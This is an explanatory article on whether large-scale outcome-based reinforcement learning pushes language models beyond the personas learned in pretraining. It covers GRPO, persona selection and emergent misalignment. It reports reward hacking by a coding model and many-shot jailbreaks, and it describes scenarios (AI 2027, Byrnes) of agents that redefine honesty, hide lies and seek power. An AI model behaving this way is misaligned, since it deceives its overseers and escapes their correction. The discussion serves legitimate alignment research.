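# Does large-scale outcome-based reinforcement learning take language models outside the personas learned in pretraining?

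## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the question in dispute

A large language model acquires its abilities and habits in two phases of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of books, news stories, code and forum threads. In post-training, its developers turn that predictor into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers; preference training, in which it learns from judgments about which answers are better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which it attempts tasks whose results a program can check.

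Developers have recently shifted a lot of computing power to reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about how it changes language models. One view is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and the AI assistant is one of these characters, selected and refined by later training. Another is that long training on outcomes alone creates tendencies that none of the characters had. The answer affects how well people can predict a model's behavior by asking what sort of person would act as it does, and whether developers can make models safer by changing the characters in the pretraining text.

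### How a text predictor comes to write characters

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any later training. Predicting text well requires much more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model must have learned how to multiply. Predicting what people in a text will say and do requires a similar kind of knowledge. In another of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. Continuing that story sensibly requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants.

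A prompt also gives the model evidence about who is writing, and the model continues accordingly. Suppose the prompt is the heading "Remarks by President Barack Obama, Cleveland, Ohio", followed by "Thank you! Everybody, please have a seat." The most likely next words are ones Obama would have spoken, so a good predictor produces his cadence and his policies without being told to imitate him. If the heading is instead the name of a gardening forum, the same model may write as someone annoyed about tomato blight. In this literature, a persona is a character of this kind, whether human, fictional or artificial, that the model can simulate because pretraining text contained such characters.

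Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model without further training. They format the prompt as a transcript between a human and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues describe an early version that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Post-training adjusts the model's weights to improve the Assistant's turns. The Assistant is the persona whose turns the model writes when it answers a user, while the product people use is the whole underlying system. Much of the dispute is over whether the persona accounts for everything the system does.

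### How outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the model

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the final result of an attempt (a correct answer, passed tests, a finished task) and ignores the intermediate steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally defines this reward as zero at every token except the last, where the whole response receives a single score.

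A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It works on one problem at a time. The model first produces a group of rollouts, a rollout being one complete attempt sampled from the model during training. A checking program scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and computes an "advantage":

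$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model answers the earlier multiplication problem, whose answer is 9,716, correctly once in four attempts.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,716 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
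| 2 | 9,616 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 9,706 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 8,716 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. (Some implementations divide by three instead of four to compute the variance, which gives normalized rewards of +1.5 and −0.5.) The final step changes the model's weights to make the tokens of rollout 1 more probable and those of the other rollouts less probable. Training then moves to the next problem, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times.

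If all four rollouts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on the model's reward-driven update. A rare success gets a large advantage, about +7.9 for one correct rollout in a group of 64. Groups of roughly that size are not unusual. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than older methods used, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others in its group.

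*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO also gives every step of a rollout the same credit, whatever that step contributed. If rollout 1 contained a useless digression before the right answer, the digression would get +1.73, just as the multiplication does. Such accidents should mostly average out over many problems, but the signal is coarse, and it gets coarser as tasks get longer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens with a single reward each in its announcement *Introducing Composer 2.5*. If a model tries to call a nonexistent tool partway through such a rollout, gets an error and carries on, its final reward will barely change. Cursor added a separate training signal to correct these local mistakes. Without such a signal, habits that neither help nor hurt the result can stay the same or drift.

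GRPO is at least approximately an on-policy method, because the model learns from rollouts sampled from the current model and not from text written by others. It is only approximate when a slightly older copy does the sampling, as is usually the case. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the copy that produced it. GRPO also clips this ratio. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, for example, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20 percent more likely than it was under the older copy, raising its probability further brings no additional gain from that batch. Clipping limits the size of a single update, but it does much less to limit the total change over many updates, since the next batch comes from a newer copy and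 the ratio starts again from one.

### What the objective contains

Without the clipping and the bookkeeping, the quantity that training tries to increase is:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response (called a policy in reinforcement learning). A prompt $x$ comes from a collection of tasks $D$, the model samples a rollout $y$, and $R(x,y)$ is the score. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and rollouts, so the first term is the model's average score.

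The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for assigning probabilities different from those of a reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen earlier version of the model. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reference is typically either the initial base model or the model after supervised fine-tuning. The choice matters for the dispute because, if the reference is the fine-tuned model, the penalty holds the model near an Assistant that developers have already shaped, and only indirectly near the base model. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average, over the model's rollouts, of the logarithm of the ratio between a rollout's probability under the current model and its probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

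Suppose the reference model solves the multiplication problem one time in four, and that after training the model produces only those correct solutions, in the same relative proportions as before. Each solution is now four times as likely, so the divergence on this prompt is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the reference model had solved the problem only once in a million tries, the divergence would be about 13.8. The penalty on divergence therefore rises the rarer the trained behavior was in the reference model, but only logarithmically.

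An anchor is anything in training that keeps the model near a reference, and the KL penalty is the most explicit one. Developers can set the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ to zero, which removes the starting model from the objective. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* does this for simplicity and to save memory.

### What "leaving the pretraining distribution" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, which call for different evidence.

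One sense of "outside" concerns outputs. A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. For a language model, this set is too large to be a useful boundary, since almost any string gets some tiny probability. A more useful boundary is practical support, the set of outputs likely enough to appear in a stated number of samples. A model trained with reinforcement learning has moved outside the base model's practical support when it regularly writes things that the base model would not produce in, for instance, a million samples. Researchers can check this fairly directly by sampling, as long as they fix the prompt and the number of samples in advance.

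Another concerns dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way across many situations, as distinct from the ability to do so once. Cursor deleted features from codebases and trained its model Composer 2.5 to rebuild them. In one instance the model found a leftover type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. These are episodes of reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. A disposition would be a general tendency to look for such routes, in coding and elsewhere. Even that would be a departure from the pretraining personas only if none of them explains it, which is debatable here because a clever contractor who is paid per passing test might do the same.

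How much a character can explain depends on how freely one may combine traits. Pretraining text may contain no Victorian botanist who writes database software, yet a base model could probably write one. If every such composite counts as a pretraining persona, then hardly any behavior could show that a model has left. If none does, every assistant left long ago. Marks and colleagues themselves name desirable traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. A model that combined these with an ordinary helpful temperament would sit somewhere in between. I would put the useful line at prediction, if the report allowed a first person; 

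A workable criterion is that a character explains a disposition if someone who knew the character would have expected the disposition.

The remaining claim is that, after reinforcement learning, a model might rely on internal mechanisms that pretraining did not build for simulating characters. Such a model could still sound like a person, so researchers have to examine its internal computations as well as its text.

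Training can take a model outside the pretrained personas in one of these respects but not in another. Suppose a company invents a command language for its coding agent, in which every edit must begin with a checksum of the lines it replaces. No human ever wrote this way, and without instructions the base model has no practical chance of producing a valid command. After training, the agent writes the commands fluently, so its outputs are outside the base model's practical support. Yet it may behave throughout like a careful programmer who reads before editing and admits mistakes, a character common in the pretraining text. If so, the agent has learned a new notation, but its dispositions are still those of a pretrained persona. We can infer little about the machinery from the fluent commands alone.

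Marks and colleagues offer a contrasting hypothetical. A model has learned two characters: Alice, whose knowledge reaches 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Training might produce an Alice who lies, or it might produce a switch, so that the model writes as Alice until the Olympics come up and then as Bob, who really doesn't know about them. With the switch, each reply is one that a pretraining character would give, but the system as a whole conceals information even though neither character does. A questioner might tell the two outcomes apart by asking about the Olympics and events in 2022 in the same message, since Bob wouldn't know about either.

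### The three views

According to the selection view, later training selects and refines a persona learned in pretraining. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one version of this view. People who hold the view expect to predict how a trained model will behave by asking what sort of character would have behaved in the ways that training rewarded.

On the departure view, enough outcome-based reinforcement learning produces dispositions that no pretraining persona had. This training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so with enough of it the model's dispositions should come to reflect the tasks and the scoring more than any character in the pretraining text.

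The starting-point view is that reinforcement learning can go beyond pretraining, but pretraining determines where it starts and which behaviors it is likely to find. Training can reinforce only behavior that the model samples, so it favors what the base model already tends to do.

The invented command language is consistent with all of these views. They differ mainly on dispositions and on how much training it takes to change them.

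### Why scale raises the question now

Until recently, language models received too little reinforcement learning to give the departure view much support. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the model's full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, of which post-training took about 5,000, or less than 0.2 percent. Seven months later, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that the company scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than the pretraining of the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85 percent of the compute to "additional training and RL", a category that also includes training other than reinforcement learning. These are companies' claims about their own products, and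 the Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 announcements don't give GPU hours that would let outsiders check them.

Independent analysis is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget partly to OpenAI's decision to prioritize post-training, where extra compute brought larger improvements. A controlled study of small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), suggests why developers might do this. When the total compute budget was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent in a model with 20 million parameters. The study also gives some support to the starting-point view, though it measures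 success on tasks, not character, in models far smaller than commercial ones.

The growth in reinforcement learning compute may not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from using 100 times more compute to answer typically takes 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. He argues that such increases were possible only because developers started from a very low base, and that they will soon be impractical. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes as much as ten pretraining runs.

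Compute is also a poor measure of how far a model has moved. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating rollouts, and a right-or-wrong verdict gives at most one bit of information about each rollout, whereas pretraining supplies a target at every token. Reinforcement learning could therefore use half of a model's training compute and account for much less than half of its character. Marks and colleagues accept that a massive increase in post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop goal-directed behavior that belongs to no persona. Their impression is that personas did not become less useful for predicting the behavior of AI assistants during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they report no measurement of this.

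## The view that training selects and refines a pretrained character

Marks and colleagues have made the fullest case for the selection view, though they do not claim the underlying idea is new. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model trained on text by many writers learns to infer the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote a given passage. In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds drew a similar distinction for chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In "the void" (2025), nostalgebraist stressed how little the first developers had specified about the Assistant, which left the model to guess the rest.

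Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, claims that the changes from post-training happen "roughly within the space of existing personas."

### Training as evidence about a character

On this account, a pretrained model has a distribution over the characters that the Assistant might turn out to be. It might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. When developers train the model to answer input $x$ with response $y$, the characters who would probably have given that answer gain weight and the others lose it. This has the form of Bayes' rule, where $c$ is a candidate character:

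$$P(c \mid x, y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid x, c')\,P(c')}$$

Suppose a user asks for help with a web application, and the training example is a reply whose code has an undisclosed security hole. The Assistant might be a conscientious programmer, a careless one or a saboteur. The numbers below are invented.

| Character | Weight before training | Chance of writing the hole unasked | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
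| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientious programmer | 90% | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.03% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 43.3% | 8.3% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 48.1% | 91.7% |

The saboteur is very unlikely at the start but by far the most likely character after two examples. The careless programmer becomes more likely at first, then less likely, because carelessness doesn't produce a hole every time. If the saboteur gives a hostile answer to questions unrelated to code 10 percent of the time and the others never do, the chance of a hostile answer to such a question rises from 0.1 percent to 4.8 percent after one example and 9.2 percent after two, even though none of the training examples contained a hostile answer. If the user had asked for the security hole, all three characters might have supplied it, and their probabilities would barely have changed. Developers use this in a technique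 called inoculation prompting.

After training, the model still has a distribution over characters rather than one fixed character, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. An attacker fills the prompt with examples of the Assistant obeying harmful requests, which are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant obeys any request.

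The account also allows for new skills. No character from pretraining knows Anthropic's syntax for calling tools. When a model learns this syntax, Marks and colleagues describe it as learning that the Assistant, still a character the model enacts, knows the syntax.

### Is fine-tuning just conditioning?

In the strictest version of the view, fine-tuning only conditions the model's predictions on new evidence. The fine-tuned model is still purely a text predictor, with a revised estimate of who is writing. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why.

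In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered two tasks, left the choice to a coin flip, and broke off just before the result. The task for heads was working out a dice probability, which is among the tasks this model most prefers, and the task for tails was writing a script to calculate how best to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, with other tasks and with the sides of the coin swapped, it systematically favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Its pretrained base model typically gave each outcome a probability near 50 percent.

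If training had only taught the model more about the Assistant, the model would have no reason to predict that a user's coin will land the way the Assistant prefers. One possible reply is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including other people's turns. This explanation still attributes the preference to a persona, but it is inconsistent with the strict claim that training only teaches the model about the Assistant, because training has also changed the model's predictions about other things.

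A commenter under the post suggested a different refinement, in which fine-tuning might favor characters that small changes to the model's weights can reach, as well as characters that are common in the pretraining text. In the proposed test, researchers would train a model on documents about two invented assistants: John, who likes football, Renaissance art and the beach, and Sam, who likes basketball, Dutch Golden Age art and the beach. They would then train the model to like the beach and see which other tastes it picked up. They could also vary the order of the documents. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent pieces of evidence doesn't change the final probabilities, so a large effect of order would show that the model's starting position matters in a way that conditioning doesn't account for.

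### How narrow training spreads

The best-known evidence for the selection view is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the user asked for ordinary help and the reply contained an undisclosed security vulnerability. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying it wanted to harm or dominate humans, about 20 percent of the time. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions, and neither did a control model trained on secure code.

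Learning to write bad code probably leads a model to talk of ruling humanity because the kind of person who writes bad code deliberately might also say such things. Owain Evans, one of the researchers on the study, gives this explanation in an interview that Qureshi summarizes, saying that the model is most likely playing a role. When OpenAI replicated the experiment, its model wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona." The phrase suggests that the model had learned more than a coding habit, though a chain of thought is not a reliable record of what a model computes.

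Malice may be a special case, because safety training pushes against it and almost any disturbance might weaken that training. The bird-name experiment avoids this problem. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it claimed that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Weakened safety training would not explain this, because safety training is not what keeps a model's answers in the present century. The simplest explanation is that people who used those names lived at that time. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil one.

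Plain statements can have similar effects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German," but on no examples of anyone answering in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. This should not have happened if training only strengthened responses the model had practiced, but it makes sense if the model had learned a fact about Pangolin and used it to play the character.

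Other evidence comes from behavior that training had no apparent reason to produce. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies." A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The panic matters most to the dispute because a reward for playing well should, if anything, have discouraged it. A human player in trouble might well panic, though, and the pretraining text includes many people who do.

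These results are strong evidence that characters shape how models generalize, but they are less direct evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning. The insecure-code and bird-name models learned from small sets of written examples, where every response contained clues about its author. In outcome-based training, the model generates its own responses. A response that passes the tests may fit a diligent programmer and a crafty one equally well, in which case the reward does little to favor either character. The character account can still describe such training, but it is less useful for predicting the result.

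### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A commenter under the post objected that most of the evidence would have supported the theory whichever way it came out. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, the theory's supporters could have said that writing secure code is hard, that most people who get it wrong are well-meaning but badly taught, and that the model had correctly inferred that the Assistant was incompetent, not wicked. The commenter therefore wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

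Marks replied that the training examples don't look like honest mistakes. He estimated that about a sixth of them insert `chmod 777`, a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file, when nobody asked for it. Another example, which he picked at random, came from a telehealth app. The reply ran user-submitted data through a Python function whose documentation warns, in a large red box, against doing this with untrusted data. The model had only a few lines to fill in, and they always contained a vulnerability. Marks thought it implausible that such behavior goes with good intentions more than with malice or sarcasm. He added that emergent misalignment was one of the results that had persuaded him and other skeptics to take personas seriously, so he had not gone looking for evidence to fit a theory he already held.

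The commenter was not convinced. Many developers write code with obvious holes, and some run `chmod 777` to make an error message go away. If bad engineers vastly outnumber saboteurs, even very bad code usually comes from a bad engineer. The commenter suspected hindsight, and said that only a prediction registered before the result could rule it out. But the commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, because that would require an obscure internet subculture that uses 19th-century bird names for fun and outweighs all the text from the 19th century.

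I think Marks has the better argument about base rates. He pointed out that the fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before fine-tuning. If saboteurs are more likely than other programmers to write a given example, training on it increases their weight, however rare they were to begin with. The rarer they were, the more evidence it takes for them to dominate, but thousands of examples that all contain a security hole are a lot of evidence.

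The charge of hindsight is harder to dismiss. Marks conceded that he would not have counted a null result as strong evidence against personas. He can still consistently count the positive result as strong evidence for them if it was unlikely on every theory but much less unlikely on his. With invented numbers, suppose emergent misalignment had a 30 percent chance if the persona account is right and a 2 percent chance if it is wrong. Seeing it then multiplies the odds in favor of the account by 15, while not seeing it would have multiplied them by about 0.7. But nobody wrote down such numbers beforehand. The theory predicts the direction of the change much better than its size, and it gave no reason to expect 20 percent rather than 2. Marks and colleagues list testing new predictions and defining a persona precisely among the work still to do.

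They also offer an explanation for behavior that seems to fit no character, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounting the letters in "strawberry." Marks and colleagues compare these errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. In either case, the author is still writing a character. The error would suggest otherwise only if it had some other explanation, for example if the numbers in the dialogue were a coded message to readers. The comparison is reasonable for a miscounted letter, which serves no purpose. It would be much less convincing for strange behavior that reliably earned reward, because mistakes in portraying a character should not be so consistently useful.

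### Why personas might carry the agency

Even if a language model uses characters, its goal-directed behavior may not come from them. Reinforcement learning can produce such behavior without characters, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that in language models the behavior does come from characters.

One reason for this view is that post-training may teach little that is fundamentally new. A base model has seen good and bad code and can write both, so training it to write good code may mostly bring out an ability it already had. The less a model learns after pretraining, the less opportunity it has to acquire goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how much models learn in post-training, and they cite findings on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language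 models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire the ability to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect this reason for the view to weaken as post-training grows.

The other reason applies even if post-training is extensive. A base model can already simulate agents with many different goals in many different circumstances. Post-training requires one more agent, mostly in conversations, and rewards behavior that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show. Adjusting the existing machinery is a much more direct way to produce that behavior than building a second system for pursuing goals. Marks and colleagues compare this to vertebrate forelimbs, which evolved as the bones of a common ancestor were adapted for different purposes,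 rather than as a new kind of limb alongside the old one.

The analogy better supports the claim that training reuses pretrained machinery than the claim that it preserves character. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper share the same basic bone structure, but nobody could have predicted how a bat flies by watching their common ancestor walk. In an exchange under the post, a participant who expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant agreed that something descended from the Assistant would remain, but that it would look less and less like any pretraining persona. The selection view holds in full only if training also rewards behavior that some recognizable character would show.

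Marks and colleagues accept that this condition might fail if developers trained models on tasks far from anything a person does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or genomic data, or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories at once. Writing software is much closer to human work, and programmers appear often in the pretraining text. If they are right, the kind of task may matter as much as the amount of training. The critical essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* goes further and treats persona theory as incomplete even for current models, though it grants that concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" are real features of the space of personas and fairly easy to select.

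The available characters also change over time. Later models are pretrained on text about earlier AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues think each generation may add to the concept of an assistant that the next one draws on. A habit that reinforcement learning produced in one model, and that no character had at the time, could therefore become part of a persona its successor learns in pretraining.

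## The view that enough reinforcement learning builds dispositions no character had

People who hold the departure view doubt that training will keep rewarding only what a recognizable character would do, but they disagree about what will happen instead. Some expect training to distort the Assistant character. Others argue that no character can guide a system smarter than any person, that learning from outcomes produces a different kind of agent, or that goals can form in the mechanisms that choose among characters.

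### A character that training bends

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how training could gradually distort a model's identity. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a series of increasingly capable agents. The account begins much like the selection view. Pretraining gives the model circuitry for simulating any author and for choosing which author to simulate. Alignment training then fixes some of the settings that control this choice, so that the model always writes as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. The distortion comes from later "agency training" on long tasks.

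Reinforcement learning can distort what a model's own concepts mean. If overstating its progress earns more reward, a model can keep the word "honest" but require less of it, so that convenient phrasing and claims it isn't sure are true no longer count as lies. Training can also distort how the model weighs its commitments against each other. Because it has to be helpful and harmless as well as honest, it may decide that a lie is acceptable when the assigned task requires one, although it would have rejected that reasoning before agency training.

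Training can also turn means into ends. Suppose an agent at first gathers information and resources because it reasons, each time, that they will help it meet the user's needs. That reasoning uses computation and occasionally leads to a worse result, so rollouts that skip it score slightly better. Training gradually removes the reasoning but keeps the habit, and the agent ends up gathering resources whether or not a user benefits. The strength of the pressure to drop the reasoning depends on the reward. If rollout length doesn't affect the score, a few hundred tokens spent recalling the user's purpose lower it only when they lead to a worse result. A tight limit on time or tokens would make the pressure constant.

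By the end of the scenario, the agent's central drives include writing code that works, finding problems quickly and budgeting computing power, along with less explicit drives to gain knowledge and power. Individual copies don't care about being shut down, which happens to them all the time, but the collective tries to preserve itself and expand its influence. It would be hard to name a character with that combination of traits. The scenario is a forecast in narrative form, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but gives no evidence of how often it operates.

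Kokotajlo asked in the comments on the persona selection post how the scenario differed from the post's theory. Marks agreed with the early stages but couldn't tell what the later ones implied. The model might be enacting a worse Assistant, or the Assistant might be explaining less and less of what the model did. He asked whether useful subgoals that become ends belong to the Assistant or to the language model. Kokotajlo answered that they belong to the Assistant throughout the scenario, but that the term becomes misleading because reinforcement learning has by then made the model quite different from a text predictor. They eventually agreed that a descendant of the Assistant would remain but come to resemble no pretraining persona.

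This version of the departure view is about dispositions and does not require new machinery for pursuing goals, since the final agent develops from the original character. It differs from the selection view in how a fault should spread. If training selects characters, a model that learns to overstate its test results should become more like a person who does that, and so less candid about other things too. If training reshapes a character, the model should become less candid where candor lowers its reward and stay candid elsewhere, while still calling itself honest. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing checkpoints from one long training run. But people compartmentalize too, and a salesman who exaggerates at work may be scrupulous at home. The pattern would therefore count against the selection view mainly if the boundary between candid and uncandid behavior followed the details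 of the scoring more closely than a person's excuses would.

### No character to imitate

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a March 2026 essay, accepts persona theory as roughly true but argues that it fails for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Pretraining text contains no examples of real superintelligence, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate how its character would behave.

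According to the essay, a persona influences both which options a model thinks of and how it judges them. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way. A friendly character wouldn't think of kicking the baby aside. If the idea did come up, the character would foresee that getting the coffee this way meant kicking a baby, and would choose something else. Both influences depend on knowing how friendly people feel about babies. A superintelligence would also have to make choices about things no author had a concept for. The essay's example, made up of nonsense words, is what a virtuous Claude of 2026 would think about "plorking humanity's greenge." The character has no attitude to this, so the model's attitude has to come from the way training generalizes.

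People also come to face questions that their younger selves could not have understood. In the essay's tentative account, people have one model of how the world is and another of how they would like it to be, and they keep adjusting each to fit the other as they learn. Large amounts of reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics would be a different process, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the same values. The author, who claims no exact knowledge of either process, compares this in the comments to two people shooting at a wall in the dark, one with a paintball and the other with an arrow that will probably miss the paint.

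The analogy works best if the two shots are independent, but here they are not, because a language model begins with a detailed representation of human values. How far the model ends up from those values would then depend on how much later training changes it.

The essay drew several replies:

- One commenter pointed out that humans have no kind superintelligences to imitate either, and that the essay compares a specific training method with an unspecified ideal of human growth. Embryo selection might be fairly safe but would hit a ceiling, while direct brain augmentation could have many of the same problems as reinforcement learning. This makes the comparison fairer without making the model any safer.
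- Another saw no reason to expect a sudden break. A model will not notice one day that it is superintelligent and start guessing how superintelligences behave. The motivations that training has reinforced all along should mostly persist. What could change is how they show. A persona that only displayed virtue, or that resented its work, might act differently once it had enough power to ignore people. That would be a bad character that training had selected earlier, so the selection view can account for it.
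- A third suggested training human-level AI safety researchers, a kind of character the pretraining text does contain, and leaving the harder problem to them. They would still have to solve it.

The most technical reply concerned what the model learns from. In GRPO, the successful rollouts come from the model itself, so it learns from its own persona's lucky attempts. A commenter imagined an ordinary engineer who always happens to try the right approach first. Each choice is in character, but a long run of them is very unlikely. If an agent picks the better of two equally likely options at each of 40 steps, it does what the starting model would do about once in a trillion attempts. Nobody has met an engineer who never takes a wrong turn, and it is less clear what such a person would want than what an ordinary engineer wants.

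The extrapolation argument is also about dispositions, but it applies only once a model's abilities go well beyond those of the people who wrote its training text. If it is right, the character will hold up on familiar questions but drift from what thoughtful people would endorse as the questions become stranger, even if training never rewards anything bad. The selection view is little help with these stranger questions, because its predictions are based on the training text, which doesn't cover them.

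### Learning from outcomes instead of people

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, considers an AI that could build up innovative companies for years, or invent new scientific paradigms, without human help. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and then does it. The other is consequentialism, in which the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them.

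Byrnes argues that consequentialism is ruthless by default because the search will use any means that serves the objective. An agent that loses reward for lying learns to avoid getting caught, since undetected lies aren't penalized. He cites the experience of people who built such agents before language models became dominant and found that their programs regularly exploited loopholes in their objectives. Imitators don't have this problem by default, because the people they imitate are not ruthless.

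These premises do not imply that current language models have left their personas. Byrnes thinks these models get almost all of their abilities from pretraining, and he worries mainly about a different kind of system that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world. He expects language models to keep relying on imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond human knowledge and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If someone does get them far beyond human knowledge, he thinks it will be by making them consequentialist, which will also make them ruthless.

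To illustrate what he means by going far beyond the training data, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and industry. He thinks current language models could not do it. To have a chance, they would have to keep updating their weights with what they discovered, and they would need a way to decide which discoveries to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate until the system failed. Judging ideas by their results would prevent this, but over the centuries, training on those results would dilute everything the models had learned in pretraining, including their niceness.

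A commenter proposed mixing character training into the whole process. Byrnes replied that such training works because, in human text, a promise to be honest tends to precede honest statements. The further a model's weights drift from that text, the less reason we have to expect this pattern to hold. Developers could use a frozen early model as the judge, but strong optimization would probably produce outputs that fool it.

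Humans are a difficulty for the argument, because they pursue goals well enough to build civilizations, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks an equivalent for AI is probably possible, but that nobody knows how to build it. One commenter doubted that a special mechanism was necessary. The commenter argued that people evolved under pressure to convince others that they were good allies, and that overseers could put much more pressure on an AI because they can see all its behavior and examine its internals. Byrnes answered that a ruthless agent can copy any honest behavior that earns reward. In his view, reward would at best favor neither the honest agent nor the ruthless one, and would more likely favor the ruthless one because it also cheats when nobody is looking.

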